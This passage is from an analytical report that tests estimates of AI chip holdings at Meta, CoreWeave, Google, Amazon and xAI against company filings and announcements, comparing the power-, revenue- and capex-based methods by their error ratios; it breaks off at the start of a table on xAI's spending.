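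Omdia's 2024 figures also came out eleven months after Zuckerberg's post, and outsiders can't tell whether its analysts took his numbers into account. Meta may also have changed its plans in the meantime. Epoch AI suggests that Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells than it had expected in January.

### Owned or running

In its 2024 model, Epoch AI attributed 7.5 to 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales to a buyer that was presumably Meta. Nvidia sold roughly 3 million H100e between early 2022 and July 2024, so Meta's share would have been 225,000 to 450,000 H100e. Meta would then have needed another 150,000 to 375,000 H100e in the following five months to reach 600,000. The estimate is therefore of little help in judging whether Meta reached that total.

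The version that Epoch AI published in September 2026 directly estimates Meta's holdings at the end of 2024. The median is 829,000 H100e, with about 603,000 from Nvidia and 220,000 from AMD (medians from a simulation do not add up exactly). A footnote in the documentation gives the total as "over 700k", perhaps from an earlier run of the model. To estimate how many chips were running, Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag of about one quarter. In the model, Meta's fleet one quarter earlier was 68% of its year-end size, so an estimated 562,000 H100e were running at the end of 2024, with a 90% range of 368,000 to 778,000.

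The error therefore depends on whether Zuckerberg meant chips Meta would own or chips it would have running. The same question applies to Omdia's count, which is an estimate of purchases. The table applies the 68% to both and gives the error ratio against 600,000 H100e in brackets.

| Estimate for the end of 2024 | If Meta meant chips owned | If Meta meant chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia's figures | 602,000 (1.00) | about 410,000 (0.68) |
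| Epoch AI | 829,000 (1.38) | 562,000 (0.94) |

The two estimates can't both be accurate. If Meta had 600,000 H100e in total, including GPUs not yet running, Omdia's estimate was right and Epoch AI's was 38% too high. If 600,000 counts only the GPUs that were running, Epoch AI's estimate was only 6% too low and Omdia's left out about a third of the fleet. If Meta fell well short of its target or went well past it, neither column applies.

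Zuckerberg's wording doesn't settle the question, because he spoke of what Meta would "have", but Fortune reported that the H100s would be online in its data centres. The evidence on Microsoft also suggested that Omdia's purchase figures were too low, or at least left out much of the hardware in use. Both points slightly favour the second column.

Epoch AI's range for chips owned, 658,000 to 1.05 million, also excludes the 600,000 figure. Its range for chips running includes that figure but is very wide. Much of the width comes from the deployment lag, for which Epoch AI says detailed evidence is lacking. Changing only the lag, from half a quarter to two quarters, lowers the share of chips running from 84% to 47%, or from about 700,000 to 390,000 of the 829,000 H100e owned.

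Epoch AI also knew Meta's target when it made its estimate. It notes that its figure for Meta's Nvidia chips happens to match Zuckerberg's 600,000, but this means little because his total included AMD and other GPUs too. The AMD parts of the two estimates, 220,000 and 228,000, agree largely because Epoch AI based Meta's share of AMD's sales on Omdia's figures.

### The target for 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced on Facebook that Meta would bring about 1 gigawatt of computing online during the year and end it with "more than 1.3 million GPUs", as quoted in TweakTown's *Mark Zuckerberg teases $65B plan on building 1.3 million AI GPU datacenter*. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta plans $60-65bn capex on AI data center boom* took the 1.3 million to be the whole fleet, which is the natural reading. Whether Meta reached that total should be treated as unknown. Meta did depart from the plan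 at least on spending. Fortune (2025) reported that it meant to invest $60 billion to $65 billion that year, while Epoch AI puts its actual capex at $72 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Meta owned 2.31 million H100e and had 1.72 million running. These estimates are 78% and 32% above Zuckerberg's target of 1.3 million, but the percentages don't measure error, because this time he counted GPUs rather than H100e. The 1.3 million GPUs would amount to 1.3 million H100e if they were all Hoppers, and 3.3 million if they were all the Blackwells used in GB200 systems. The estimate of chips owned is consistent with the target if about half of Meta's GPUs were Blackwells, and the estimate of chips running is consistent with it if about a fifth were.

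Assuming a typical mix of chips narrows this down somewhat. For OpenAI's fleet at the same date, Epoch AI assumes about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, based on Nvidia's sales. With that mix, 1.3 million GPUs would be about 2.1 million H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate for Meta would be 10% too high for chips owned or 18% too low for chips running. But Meta's fleet isn't typical. Epoch AI thinks about a fifth of Meta's computing power comes from AMD chips, and Meta says it deploys five or six types of hardware a year. Any A100s and V100s still in the count would lower the H100e total further.

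Using the gigawatt figure avoids the problem of counting GPUs. If Meta met its 2024 target, it had 600,000 H100e running at the start of 2025. Adding one gigawatt of IT power would then have brought the total to 1.29 million H100e by the end of the year if Meta installed only H100s, or 1.81 million if it installed only GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.72 million is near the top of that range.

Reaching Epoch AI's figure with one gigawatt would require an almost complete switch to Blackwell, which seems unlikely. Chips bought in late 2024 were mostly Hoppers, and Epoch AI notes that overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations in early 2025. Some of the power may also have gone to Meta's own chip, MTIA, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals. Meta says it has deployed MTIA at scale, mainly for advertising. If Zuckerberg's gigawatt was facility power, the range falls to 1.13–1.53 million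 H100e, assuming 1.3 watts of facility power for each watt of IT power. Either Epoch AI's figure is somewhat high or Meta installed more than it had planned, which is plausible given its extra spending.

The two 2025 targets also give a rough idea of how many GPUs Meta had at the end of 2024. One gigawatt powers about 480,000 of the GPUs in GB200 systems or 690,000 H100s. Subtracting these numbers from the 1.3 million target leaves roughly 610,000 to 820,000 GPUs, if Meta retired none and had all the new ones running by the end of 2025. Omdia's purchase figures and The Next Platform's guess about older chips add up to 685,000. That total is within the range, but so is the larger fleet in Epoch AI's model.

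Only part of this fleet is available to Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The rest runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users. Epoch AI's median estimate for the laboratory is 996,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the laboratory's share is about half, an assumption it calls "pretty rough", and the resulting range is 606,000 to 1.64 million. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is 248,000. Meta's cluster of over 100,000 H100s cannot be used to check the 2024 estimate independently, because Epoch AI used the cluster to help set the share.

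Meta's more recent figures are in gigawatts. Meta described a 1-gigawatt cluster called Prometheus, then under construction, and a later one, Hyperion, that could grow to 5 gigawatts. According to The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026), a July 2026 internal memo seen by Reuters said Meta aimed to double its total computing capacity to 14 gigawatts by 2027. That implies a base of about 7 gigawatts. Seven gigawatts of GB200s would provide 8.5 million H100e, nearly four times what Epoch AI thinks Meta owned at the end of 2025, so the base probably includes ordinary servers or capacity that was not yet running. The memo also said that production of Iris, a new Meta chip that will supplement the GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, would start in September 2026. An estimate based on those two suppliers' revenue will not count Iris.

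## CoreWeave's prospectus, 2025: a filing that gives chips, power and money together

Microsoft has published no chip count and Meta announced only targets, but CoreWeave has disclosed how many GPUs it was running. CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency business and now rents computing power to AI developers. Epoch AI considers it the largest neocloud by a wide margin. When the company listed its shares in March 2025 it had to publish a prospectus, and CoreWeave's *Prospectus* contains GPU counts and power capacity for three year-ends alongside its accounts:

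| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs running at year-end | more than 17,000 | more than 53,000 | more than 250,000 |
| Active power at year-end | about 10 MW | more than 70 MW | more than 360 MW |
| Revenue | $16 million | $229 million | $1,915 million |
| Cash capex | $72 million | $2,943 million | $8,702 million |

The prospectus makes it possible to run all three calculations on the same fleet and compare each result with the company's own count. The best year for this comparison is 2024, when CoreWeave added about 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts.

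These disclosures are filings, the strongest grade, though some are firmer than others. The annual revenue and capex come from audited accounts. The GPU and power figures come from management's unaudited discussion of the business, and nearly all are given as "more than" a stated number.

CoreWeave's computing power is also unusually easy to estimate. All its GPUs come from Nvidia, as its customers' contracts require. It sells little besides computing power and leases most of its data centres, so little of its capex goes on buildings. The same methods will probably be less accurate for a hyperscaler.

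### Three methods applied to 2024

The table compares the three methods, each with two sets of inputs. The revenue method estimates the average fleet during the year, so its result should be compared with the midpoint between 53,000 and 250,000 GPUs.

| Method | Inputs | Estimate | CoreWeave's figure | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 290 MW of IT power, 1,454 watts per GPU | 199,000 added | 197,000 | 1.01 |
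| Power | 290 MW of facility power, 1.3 times the IT power | 153,000 added | 197,000 | 0.78 |
| Revenue | $2 an hour, 80% utilisation | 137,000 on average | 151,500 | 0.90 |
| Revenue | $2 an hour, 100% utilisation | 109,000 on average | 151,500 | 0.72 |
| Capex | $34,000 per GPU | 256,000 added | 197,000 | 1.30 |
| Capex | $40,000 per GPU | 218,000 added | 197,000 | 1.10 |

All of these calculations were made after the prospectus came out. They test the methods but don't show that any analyst would have picked the right inputs beforehand.

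### Power

The 1,454 watts in the first row come from the rated power of an H100 server and do not depend on CoreWeave's figures. In its model of CoreWeave, Epoch AI uses 1,472 watts, which is 290 megawatts divided by 197,000 GPUs. Using that second figure to estimate the 2024 additions would be circular, since it always gives 197,000. The evidence is that the two figures come from different sources and differ by only about 1%.

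Some of that closeness is luck, because CoreWeave rounded its numbers. If it rounded power down to the nearest 10 megawatts, and GPUs down to the nearest 10,000 in 2024 and the nearest 1,000 in 2023, the actual increases were between 280 and 300 megawatts and between 196,000 and 207,000 GPUs. The error ratio could then be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.05, which is still very good by the standards of this field.

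The result also depends on what CoreWeave means by "active power". Epoch AI assumes it means IT power, which it describes as standard practice for companies that sell computing. If it meant facility power, with the usual allowance for cooling, each new GPU would have had about 1,130 watts of IT power, less than an H100's 1,275-watt share of its server's power. The facility reading is therefore unlikely, but still possible, because a very efficient site with a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.1 would leave 1,340 watts per GPU.

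The other assumption is that the new GPUs were Hoppers (H100s or H200s). CoreWeave says only that most of its whole fleet were Hoppers. Epoch AI thinks virtually all the GPUs added in 2024 were Hoppers, because they made up 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold that year and CoreWeave did not deploy Blackwells until early 2025. The power figures support this, as older chips would have needed much less electricity.

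An analyst who knew CoreWeave's exact power in earlier years but assumed all its GPUs were H100s, at 1,454 watts each, would have underestimated how many it had. The 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 would power 48,000 H100s, compared with CoreWeave's actual 53,000 GPUs (an error ratio of 0.91). The 10 megawatts at the end of 2022 would power only 6,900, less than half of the actual 17,000 (0.40). CoreWeave's GPUs averaged under 600 watts at the end of 2022, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that it had a mix of A100s, graphics cards and other low-power chips.

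The fitted figure of 1,472 watts per H100 comes from 2024 data, so it can be tested on 2023. CoreWeave added 60 megawatts in 2023, enough for 41,000 H100s. Adding those to the 17,000 older GPUs gives 58,000, which is 9% above the actual total of 53,000. Epoch AI gets almost exactly 53,000 by assuming that CoreWeave retired about half its old GPUs during the year, which freed 5 megawatts for new ones. That may well have happened, but 2023 is a weak test of the 1,472 watts because this assumption can be adjusted to fit the total.

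### Revenue

The revenue method applies the cloud-bill calculation to the seller's revenue. It suits CoreWeave because the company charges for its platform per GPU per hour. Epoch AI uses a price of $2 an hour and 80% utilisation for CoreWeave's Hoppers in 2025. At those rates a GPU earns about $14,000 a year, so CoreWeave's 2024 revenue of $1.915 billion implies an average of 137,000 GPUs.

That is 10% below the midpoint of 151,500, but the midpoint assumes that the fleet grew steadily through the year. The quarterly revenue figures, which are unaudited, give a better idea of the timing:

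| Quarter of 2024 | Revenue | Implied average fleet | Average fleet if growth was steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $189 million | 54,000 | 78,000 |
| Second | $395 million | 113,000 | 127,000 |
| Third | $584 million | 167,000 | 176,000 |
| Fourth | $747 million | 213,000 | 225,000 |

Most of the shortfall is in the first half of the year. The fleet may have grown slowly at first, or older, cheaper GPUs may have lowered the average price while they were still a large part of the fleet. The implied fleet grew by 47,000 GPUs between the third and fourth quarters. Adding half of that growth to the fourth-quarter average gives 237,000 GPUs at the end of December, about 5% below the 250,000 CoreWeave reported. So the method works better when an analyst has quarterly revenue and wants the fleet size on a particular date.

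The 80% is harder to justify than the result suggests. Committed contracts brought in 96% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and under most of them customers pay for the GPUs they reserve whether they use them or not, so idle machines should reduce revenue by much less than 20%. The 80% probably compensates for an assumed price that is too high. Dividing 2024 revenue by the hours in the year and the midpoint fleet gives $1.44 per GPU-hour, and the same calculation for the fourth quarter gives about $1.50. Both figures slightly overstate what customers paid for GPUs, because the revenue includes storage, which CoreWeave sells separately.

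Those rates are well below the low $2s that one-year H100 rentals cost in 2024. A discount is unsurprising, because CoreWeave's contracts lasted about four years on average and its customers often paid 15 to 25% of the contract value in advance. An analyst who used the rental market rate of $2.20 and assumed full billing would have estimated an average of 99,000 GPUs, about a third too few. Estimates of a developer's chips based on its cloud bill could be too low for the same reason if the developer has signed a long contract.

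The method did much worse for 2023. At $2 per GPU-hour and 80% utilization, revenue of $229 million implies 16,000 GPUs. The midpoint was 35,000, so the error ratio is 0.47. Many of those GPUs were older models that rent for less. The H100s also contributed little if they arrived late in the year, since a GPU that goes into service in December brings in only one month's revenue that year.

Rented chips could fill some of the gap between Microsoft's estimated purchases and its reported deployments, and CoreWeave's revenue figures also give a rough idea of how much. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If it also rented 62% of CoreWeave's GPUs, it had about 94,000 on average. With steady growth, CoreWeave would have added about 60,000 GPUs for Microsoft in half a year, about a seventh of the 432,000 H100e that Microsoft apparently deployed in the six months to May 2024.

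### Capital spending

Capex was the least accurate of the three methods when the price came from outside the filing. Dividing capex by SemiAnalysis's 2023 figure of about $34,000 per GPU for a complete H100 server gives 256,000 new GPUs, 30% too many. Some of the capex paid for equipment that was not yet running or for things other than servers.

The accounts allow a better estimate of the cost per GPU. To work out how quickly its investments pay off, CoreWeave takes the increase in its property and equipment, leaves out construction in progress (mostly systems it has bought but not yet put into service), and divides by the number of GPUs that started work. It doesn't publish the result, but the same calculation is possible for the whole of 2024:

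| What counts as the cost | Amount in 2024 | Per GPU added |
|---|---|---|
| Cash capex | $8.70 billion | $44,200 |
| Increase in property and equipment, without construction in progress | $8.34 billion | $42,300 |
| Increase in technology equipment only | $7.85 billion | $39,800 |

Even the lowest of these is 17% above the $34,000 server price. The difference presumably covers networking between servers, storage, installation and interest, some of which CoreWeave adds to the recorded cost of its equipment.

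Using any of these prices to count the 2024 GPUs would be circular, as it would be with the 1,472 watts. They can be tested on 2023, but the result is poor. At $44,200 each, that year's capex would have bought 67,000 GPUs, but the fleet grew by only 36,000, an error ratio of 1.85. If CoreWeave did retire half its older GPUs, it added about 44,000 and the ratio is still 1.5. At the end of 2023, CoreWeave had $2.26 billion of construction in progress, about three quarters of its cash capex for the year. Systems typically take three months to install, and the company was growing so quickly that most of the year's spending had not produced a working GPU by year-end.

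Doubling the assumed price per GPU halves the estimated count. With $8.70 billion of capex, an analyst would estimate 290,000 new GPUs at $30,000 each and 145,000 at $60,000.

After the filing, The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* valued the fleet's bare GPUs at around $7.5 billion, or $30,000 each, and estimated that the complete systems had required roughly $15 billion of capex, or $60,000 per installed GPU. CoreWeave's accounts put the original cost of all its technology equipment in service at $9.15 billion, so the estimate for systems was about 64% too high. It was also above the $12.9 billion that CoreWeave had spent on all its property and equipment, including what was not yet in service. An outsider who knew the $9.15 billion but not the GPU count, and who assumed $60,000 per GPU, would have estimated 152,000 GPUs, about 100,000 too few.

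Dividing Microsoft's or Meta's total capex by CoreWeave's $44,200 per GPU would overestimate how many chips they bought. Data centre equipment and improvements to leased buildings added only $355 million to CoreWeave's assets in 2024, about $1,800 per GPU. A company that builds its own data centres spends far more than that per GPU.

### The fleet at the end of 2025

CoreWeave's results for the last quarter of 2025 show that it added roughly 260 megawatts of power, bringing its total to more than 850. That capacity was spread across 43 data centres, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Epoch AI notes that the company's quarterly results for 2025 included power figures but no GPU counts. It used those figures to estimate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs deployed at the end of the year, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

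This estimate is less certain than the power method's result for 2024, because CoreWeave was now installing several types of chip. The 490 megawatts added in 2025 could have powered 333,000 GPUs if all were H100s, at 1,472 watts each, or 217,000 if all were B300s, a later Blackwell model that Epoch AI puts at 2,258 watts. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a lag that fell from one quarter early in the year to about five weeks at the end. On those assumptions, it estimates that CoreWeave added 247,000 GPUs, with a 90% range of 237,000 to 258,000.

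That range looks too narrow. It covers uncertainty about Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power of Blackwell chips, but not the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips from the market as a whole. The estimate implies that a little under a quarter of the new GPUs were Hoppers. If the true share was 40%, CoreWeave added about 260,000 GPUs, just above the range. Their computing power would be about 500,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's range of 508,000 to 556,000.

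Epoch AI checked its estimate against revenue. If Hoppers rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, at 80% utilisation, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion, so the error ratio is 0.97. CoreWeave's revenue was already public when Epoch AI published this check. At the same rates, the midpoint fleet of 2024 would have earned $2.12 billion, 11% more than CoreWeave earned that year. The check would reveal a fleet estimate that was wrong by half, but it can't confirm one to within a few per cent.

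A second check compares CoreWeave with OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI estimates 864 H100e per megawatt. At that density, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate. Both figures are Epoch AI's and rely on similar assumptions about the power each chip uses, so they were likely to be close.

Epoch AI also estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, including some that were waiting for power. Its documentation puts the number waiting at 79,000, but adding that to the deployed fleet would give about 576,000. The 79,000 appears to be all the GPUs CoreWeave was expected to install in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave had already bought about 40% of them. Adding only that 40%, about 32,000 GPUs, to the deployed fleet would give just under 530,000, which is close to the published figure.

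On CoreWeave's earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, management said the company had deployed over 50,000 Grace Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings. This remark, quoted by Epoch AI, is the closest the company has come to giving a newer count. At Epoch AI's wattages, 50,000 Grace Blackwells would use 104 to 113 megawatts, less than half of what CoreWeave added that quarter. The remark is consistent with the estimate, but it would also be consistent with a much smaller or larger fleet.

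## Chips designed by Google and Amazon, 2024 to 2026

CoreWeave bought all its GPUs from Nvidia, so Nvidia's prices and power ratings were enough to estimate its fleet. Google and Amazon also buy from Nvidia, but each designs its own AI chips. Google's are called Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, and Amazon's main line is called Trainium. Nvidia earns nothing from these chips, so an analyst who divides up Nvidia's revenue will miss them.

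Amazon published a count of one of its chips in February 2026. Google had published nothing similar as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data, so estimates of Google's TPUs can only be compared with other estimates.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Analysts can therefore start their estimates from Broadcom's revenue, much as they start from Nvidia's for other companies.

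Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue for its fiscal 2024. Its executives have said that custom processors bring in 65 to 70% of this revenue and networking products the rest, which puts processor revenue at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other large customer that year, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For fiscal 2025, applying the same processor share to AI chip revenue of $20 billion gives about $12 billion for Google, if it accounted for 90% of the processor revenue, as some analysts estimate.

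The next step needs a price, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The TPU v6e, the main model of 2025, costs roughly $1,750 to make. Google would pay $3,500 for it if Broadcom's margin were 50%, and $5,000 if it were 65%. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 43% more chips. Epoch AI thinks the margin is around 60% and uses a median price of $4,100. A semiconductor research firm's prices for the v6e and two earlier models are close to Epoch AI's, but its price for the newer TPUv7 is $8,000, compared with Epoch AI's $12,000.

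The mix of models matters even more than the price. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, a v6e is worth about 0.93 H100e and the older v5e only 0.20, but the v6e costs only about 50% more. A billion dollars therefore buys 74,000 H100e of v5e chips or 226,000 H100e of v6e chips. Google says little about which models it is buying, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded from their feedback that Google had switched to new models faster than previously assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

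### Two estimates of Google's fleet

In late 2024, the forum writer who had estimated Microsoft's fleet from Meta's target put Google's at 1 to 1.5 million H100e at year-end. The writer calculated from Google's capex that the company was spending just under $4 billion a quarter on TPUs and about $1.8 billion on Nvidia chips. The writer rounded the ratio to 2 to 1 and assumed that a dollar spent on TPUs bought as much computing power as a dollar Microsoft spent on GPUs.

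Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for the same date is 1.36 million H100e (90% range 1.09 to 1.71 million), which is inside the forum writer's range and 9% above its midpoint. This agreement between two estimates doesn't show that either is right. They also aren't independent, because both used Bloomberg's figures for Google's share of Nvidia's revenue, and one of Epoch AI's analysts had commented on a draft of the forum estimate.

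The totals agree more closely than the inputs. Epoch AI's estimate of $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs in 2024 is slightly less than the roughly $8 billion that Google's 8% share implies it spent on Nvidia's computing products. That makes the ratio of TPU spending to Nvidia spending about 0.9 to 1, less than half what the forum writer assumed. Epoch AI still attributes 916,000 of Google's H100e to TPUs and 433,000 to Nvidia, a ratio of 2.1 to 1, because in its model a dollar spent on TPUs buys Google more than twice as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's products. If Epoch AI is right, the forum writer overestimated the spending on TPUs and underestimated how much computing power each dollar bought, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Part of the gap in spending reflects different definitions, because capex pays for whole servers and Broadcom's processor revenue covers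 only the TPU modules.

A comparison with an estimate based on power is a little more informative. You and Owen (2024) set out the 2024 version of Epoch AI's method in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*. They took a SemiAnalysis report that Google's TPUs were in data centres drawing over 1 gigawatt in September 2024 and converted that power to about 650,000 H100s. The quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026, which start from Broadcom's revenue, add up to 652,000 H100e of TPUs delivered from late 2022 to the end of September 2024.

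The data are too imprecise to support such a close match. "Over 1 gigawatt" is a round minimum, and the conversion assumed that the whole fleet was as efficient as the TPU v4, an older model. The power figure also covers only chips in data centres, while the revenue figure covers all chips delivered. If chips were deployed one quarter after delivery, only 469,000 of the 652,000 would have been running, and the power-based estimate would be 39% higher than the revenue-based one.

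Google has not published its total machine learning compute. The closest it has come to a disclosure is a remark by Alphabet's chief financial officer that about half of the company's machine learning compute in 2025 went to Google Cloud.

The Broadcom method became harder to use in 2026, when Broadcom began selling TPUs to Anthropic as well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership data puts Anthropic's orders at $21 billion and its expected 2026 deliveries at about 1 gigawatt of TPUs, or roughly 600,000 TPUv7s. Attributing all of Broadcom's TPU revenue to Google would count those chips as Google's. Dividing the $21 billion by $12,000 per chip would also give 1.75 million TPUs, nearly three times as many as 1 gigawatt can power. The orders probably include complete racks or deliveries after 2026.

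### Amazon's chips before the disclosure

Trainium is harder to estimate from suppliers' accounts than TPUs are. Amazon owns Annapurna Labs, which designs its chips, and Amazon's outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Amazon's own revenue figures are also of limited use. In April 2026 Amazon put its chip business's annual revenue rate at over $20 billion, but said it would be about $50 billion if the business sold that year's chips to Amazon's cloud division and others. Both figures cover the whole chip business, including Graviton, a general-purpose processor.

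In October 2024, You and Owen saw no public evidence that Amazon had deployed its own chips on a large scale, and left them out of their estimate. The forum writer also doubted that there was much demand for Trainium, because Amazon was offering $110 million in free credits to get people to try it. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an earnings call that the company had asked its manufacturers several times for more of the new Trainium2 than it had originally planned.

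Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024 (Inferentia is an older Amazon line). Epoch AI thinks only about 300,000 of that year's chips were Trainium2s, which would leave a million older ones. A SemiAnalysis production chart implies only about 200,000 older chips. The gap matters less in terms of computing power, because each older chip is worth only about 0.19 H100e. A million of them come to 190,000 H100e, and 200,000 come to about 40,000.

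The omission by You and Owen may well have been right for October 2024, since Trainium2 launched only at the end of that year. It would have become a serious error if anyone had carried it into 2025.

### The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips

Amazon announced with its fourth-quarter results on 5 February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips (Amazon, 2026). Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes Jassy as saying "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call. The company's figure was current and fairly precise, which makes it much more useful than his remark two months earlier that over a million were in production, reported in Benzinga's *Amazon's AI Chip Trainium2 Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025). "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the count probably refers to early February, but Epoch AI still considers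 1.4 million the best figure for the end of 2025, give or take perhaps 10%.

Epoch AI had published its estimate of 2.5 million in early January, so this is one of the few cases where an estimate clearly came before the disclosure. The error ratio is 1.8. Epoch AI had also said it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

That estimate came mainly from data centres, with little help from financial figures. Amazon had built two large campuses for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, as part of a programme called Project Rainier. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate how many chips they held, and then scaled up:

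all Trainium2 = Rainier's chips ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

In the version that Epoch AI has since documented, the Indiana campus had about 714,000 chips at the end of 2025 and the Mississippi campus about 320,000, for a total of 1.03 million. Epoch AI guessed that the first share was 70 to 85% and the second 60 to 90%, which gives an estimate of 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Even this estimate is 36% above Amazon's figure, although the range includes it.

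If the campus counts are right, the two sites held 74% of all Trainium2 chips, compared with about 58% at the midpoints of Epoch AI's guesses. In that case, the model's error came from assuming too many chips at other sites. But the campus counts may also be too high. In its revised timeline, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2s by mid-2025. It also estimates that about 750,000 were running at the two campuses at that time, which would leave none for any other site.

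A forecast based on the supply chain did better. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. According to SemiAnalysis, production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 chips in 2024. The total is 1.375 million, compared with Amazon's figure of 1.4 million, an error ratio of 0.98. Some of this accuracy is luck, because the forecast was a year old and chips leave the factory well before Amazon can install them. The total also combines two sources after the fact. Epoch AI has since replaced its own estimate with Amazon's figure.

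### The Indiana campus and Anthropic's million chips

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of about 700,000 at the Indiana campus at the end of 2025 is 30% lower, but Anthropic's figure was almost four months more recent and covered every site the company used. Adding the Mississippi campus brings Epoch AI's December figure to 1.03 million, and Anthropic already had some Trainium capacity before these campuses opened. Because Anthropic gave only a minimum, its statement is consistent with Epoch AI's campus counts but can't confirm the number in Indiana.

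Amazon has been less clear about the Indiana site. It said in October 2025 that the site had nearly 500,000 Trainium2s and would reach a million by the end of the year. Its February 2026 results, as reprinted by Insight DIY, still gave "500,000+" for Project Rainier. If that was a current count for Indiana, Epoch AI's estimate of 714,000 could be as much as 43% too high. Amazon was more likely repeating its October figure, because 500,000 would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's use of over a million chips two months later.

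### What a count of Nvidia chips misses

The table shows how much of each fleet an analyst would have found by counting every Nvidia chip but no others. Epoch AI attributes nearly equal shares of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Google and Amazon, so the Amazon rows assume that Amazon's Nvidia fleet was the same size as Google's. The last column is the Nvidia count divided by the estimated total.

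| Fleet | Nvidia chips (H100e) | Own chips (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2024 | 433,000 | 916,000 | 0.32 |
| Google, end of 2025 | 1.23 million | 3.73 million | 0.25 |
| Amazon, end of 2024 | about 430,000 | 240,000–390,000 | 0.53–0.65 |
| Amazon, end of 2025 | about 1.2 million | 960,000–1.11 million | 0.53–0.56 |

A count of Nvidia chips alone would therefore have understated Google's fleet by a factor of three at the end of 2024 and four a year later, and Amazon's by a little under two. It would also have ranked Google lower. Google was fourth among the five hyperscalers in Omdia's count of Hopper purchases for 2024, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it first in total computing power, with roughly a quarter of the world's supply. Only one figure for the companies' own chips, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s, comes from a disclosure.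 The Google rows depend entirely on Epoch AI's model.

Even analysts who allowed for these chips underestimated how much computing power they would supply. The forum writer assumed that Nvidia would supply a third of the computing power Google added in 2025 and three quarters of what Amazon added. The figures in the table imply that Nvidia's share was about 22% at Google. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 million Trainium2 deliveries that year, they imply a little over half at Amazon.

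Converting all of a company's chip spending at Nvidia's prices would still underestimate the computing power of chips it designs itself. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so 1.4 million of them cost around $5.6 billion. At $30,000 per H100, an analyst would convert that sum to 187,000 H100e, about a fifth of the chips' computing power of 920,000 H100e.

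## xAI's Colossus clusters and the SpaceX prospectus of May 2026

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to develop the Grok language models, which it trains mostly in its own data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI acquired the social network X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, so after the merger its securities filing covered xAI's chips and spending.

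SpaceX filed its prospectus in May 2026 and amended it on 1 June. The amended version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes three clusters. One is in Colossus, a converted factory in Memphis, and the other two are in Colossus II, which has sites in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others using Epoch AI's conversion to H100e.

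| Cluster | GPUs | "Compute power" | Watts per GPU | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at Colossus | about 100,000 H100s | about 130 MW | 1,300 | 100,000 |
| First at Colossus II | about 110,000 GB200s | about 210 MW | 1,910 | 278,000 |
| Second at Colossus II | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 2,000 | 278,000 |

SpaceX also put the two sites' combined compute power at about 1.0 gigawatt. Its target for the next phase at Colossus II was to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts.

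The filing also gives capital spending for SpaceX's AI segment, which consists of xAI and X. SpaceX restated its accounts as if it had owned both companies all along, so the series goes back to 2023:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
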